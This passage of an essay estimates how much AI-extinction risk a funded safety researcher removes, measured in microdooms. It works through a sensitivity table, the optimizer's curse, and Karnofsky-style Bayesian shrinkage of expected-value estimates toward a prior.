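| Input | Value used | Range | Ratio after displacement | Top applicant, microdooms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile ÷ median | 7.5 | 2.7 to 16 | 2.3 to 7.0 | 1.9 to 5.1 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.7 to 7.2 | 2.2 to 5.2 |
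| Displaced person's output | 0.5 | 0 to 0.8 | 2.7 to 9.7 | 4.3 to 3.1 |
| Researchers in the field | 1,000 | 700 to 1,500 | 4.5 | 5.1 to 2.4 |
| Shape of returns | logarithmic | square root to logarithmic | 4.5 | 2.0 to 3.5 |
| Length of career | 10 years | 4 to 25 years | 4.5 | 8.9 to 1.4 |
| Points of risk removed by 100,000 people | 20 | 0.4 to 40 | 4.5 | 0.07 to 7.1 |
| All inputs together | | | 1.7 to 12 | 0.03 to 6 |

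The spread of each row is its high result divided by its low one. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the row spreads. This gives a combined spread of about 7-fold for the ratio and about 180-fold for the top applicant's microdooms.

The displaced person's output accounts for about two fifths of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio. The inequality of output accounts for a third, and ρ for the remaining quarter. If nobody is displaced, the ratio is probably between 1.4 and 4.7, and the inequality of output matters most.

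The amount of risk that research can remove accounts for almost four fifths of the variance in microdooms. Everything about the two applicants and the displaced person together accounts for about 6%. Learning much more about the applicants would therefore barely improve a funder's estimate of how much risk either would remove.

The range for removable risk is wide because informed people disagree about the total risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* takes its lowest figure, 0.38%, from forecasters in a tournament, but experts in the same tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. It also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%. The worked figure of 3.5 microdooms a year assumes that research can remove 20 percentage points of risk, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks the total is above 20%. With 4 points, the middle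 of the range on a logarithmic scale, the figure falls to 0.7.

People also disagree about how much of a given risk research could remove. In *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, the other estimate from April 2026, the cautious and central assumptions for this differ by a factor of 250.

The ranges don't account for mistakes in the model itself. For example, the logarithmic model has no dates, so a shorter career makes each year look more valuable even though the work is the same. Modelling choices like this can matter more than new data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, mainly because its developers improved how they modelled the automation of AI research.

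### Why the ratio is easier to estimate, and when it isn't

The last four inputs in the table cancel out of the ratio because they multiply both applicants' results by the same amount. The funder can therefore roughly estimate the ratio without knowing either applicant's effect on risk.

These errors cancel only if the applicants do similar work. Suppose the top applicant is a theorist whose results will take ten years to become useful, and the typical applicant tests models that companies are about to release. The theorist's work is worth something only if dangerous AI takes at least ten years to arrive. If dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the expected output ratio, before displacement, falls from 2.7 to 1.6. At 10% the ratio is about 1, and at 20% it is 0.3. The arrival date then affects the ratio as much as anything about the applicants.

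A shared error about whether the research helps at all is more dangerous, because it cancels out of the comparison. In a comment on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that the hard part is having a positive effect rather than a large one. He thinks even worthless work does harm by distracting people. Another commenter cited a calculator from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Its defaults for a small alignment project are a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good.

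If good and bad effects are the same size, a project with a 70% chance of a good effect has 40% of the expected benefit of a reliably good project. With a 45% chance, the expected effect is negative. If both applicants have the same chance of a good effect, the ratio between them is 2.7 in both cases, but at 45% the top applicant is expected to do 2.7 times as much harm as the median one. A ratio can help a funder choose between applicants only after the funder has decided that their kind of work is worth supporting.

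### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose the funder had 20 equally good applicants and estimated each one's output with a typical error of a factor of 2 in either direction. The highest estimate would usually be about 3.6 times that applicant's true output. With 100 applicants, it would be about 5.7 times. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but a funder who picks the highest one is picking the applicant whose output was most overestimated.

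Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, by Luke Muehlhauser, puts the disappointment at about two standard errors with 30 options.

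Real differences between the options reduce the problem, though less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in that paper's simulation. When each option is one standard error better than the next, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, rather than 0.22. The decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time, so a good choice can come with a badly inflated estimate.

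Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards what one would have expected without it. The calculation above already does this by using ρ, so if ρ and the assumed distribution are right, the top applicant's 2.7 needs no further discount, however many applicants the funder considered.

Shrinkage works well where people have tested it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that one version reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A company that runs many evaluations can learn from past results how much to shrink new ones, but AI safety funders have no comparable record.

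If the funder has equally good evidence about every applicant, shrinkage doesn't change their order, but it can when the evidence differs in quality. Suppose a newcomer's only paper suggests ten times the median output, and an established researcher's long record suggests five times. With σ = 1, and with ρ = 0.3 for the newcomer and 0.7 for the established researcher, their expected outputs are about 3.1 and 4.0 times the median, which puts the established researcher ahead.

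### Adjusting an estimate towards a prior

The microdoom figures have not been corrected in this way. Holden Karnofsky argued that this kind of estimate should be in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He objected to multiplying rough guesses and funding whichever charity scores highest, because that treats a wild guess and a careful measurement alike.

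His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. With that formula, three five-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

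For charities, Karnofsky proposed combining the estimate with a prior, meaning what one would believe before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the formula for him. If both have bell-curve uncertainty, the adjusted value is

(P/s² + E/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where P is the middle of the prior, s is its standard deviation, E is the estimate and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The less certain of the two gets less weight.

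Karnofsky then considered an estimate whose standard error is as large as the estimate itself. With a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X becomes X/(X² + 1) after adjustment. An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, a larger estimate of this kind should therefore persuade a funder less.

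That conclusion depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. Errors in microdoom estimates are more naturally expressed as factors than as amounts, and GiveWell notes that the same analysis works with logarithms. Suppose a funder's prior is that a good researcher removes 1 microdoom a year, give or take a factor of 10, and an applicant's own calculation gives 1,000.

| Typical error in the applicant's calculation | Typical spread of the prior | Adjusted estimate, microdooms per year |
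|---|---|---|
| factor of 10 | factor of 10 | 32 |
| factor of 100 | factor of 10 | 4 |
| factor of 10 | factor of 3 | 3.6 |

On this scale, a larger claim still produces a larger adjusted estimate as long as the typical error stays the same. But even in the most generous row, the applicant's claim shrinks by a factor of about 30. (These are medians. The mean in the first row is nearly four times higher, because the remaining uncertainty is still a factor of about 5.)

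The choice of prior therefore matters about as much as the quality of the calculation. GiveWell acknowledges that it isn't clear where a prior should come from. For a charity that treats children for worms, the prior could be the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charitable spending. For AI safety the options are worse, because nobody has measured how much risk any past project removed. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) questions whether the Bayesian remedy solves the problem. The remedy still requires judgement, since two reasonable priors in the table turn the same claim into 32 or 3.6.

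I think a funder should still make the adjustment. Leaving out the prior amounts to assuming that a researcher who removes 1,000 microdooms a year is as plausible as one who removes 1, and hardly anybody believes that.

### What rough numbers are good for

Funders can use their judgement without giving up on numbers. GiveWell used calculations as one kind of evidence among several and relied heavily on intuition. Its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that a leading source of such calculations for aid programmes turned out to be seriously flawed.

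But choosing by intuition doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic describes a donor who compares how they feel about several groups and funds the one they feel best about. That donor is still picking the highest of several uncertain impressions, and leaves no figures for anyone else to check.

Writing the figures down makes mistakes easier to find. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* put the risk at 0.75%, so a member of Samotsvety could correct it. If the paper had described the risk only as low but worth taking seriously, nobody would have noticed the 33-fold error.

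Writing out the steps also shows what people disagree about. Suppose one funder thinks a top applicant is worth nine typical ones and another thinks two. Both accept the figure of 7.5 for the inequality of output. The first assumes ρ is 0.7 and a displaced person would have produced 0.6 as much as a typical applicant, which gives 8.7. The second assumes ρ is 0.3 and nobody is displaced, which gives 1.8. They disagree only about ρ and displacement, so they could check how well their past judgements of applicants turned out and ask supervisors who would lose a place.

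*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* also suggests using a single calculator to compare causes. Someone with separate calculators for AI and pandemics could assume in each that the other risk is much larger, whereas a single calculator would force them to choose. The student who wrote it would act on a comparison between causes only if one came out at least five times better. That threshold is low for figures this uncertain. If two causes had estimates as uncertain as the microdoom figures here, with independent errors, the one that scored five times higher would actually be better only about three times in four.
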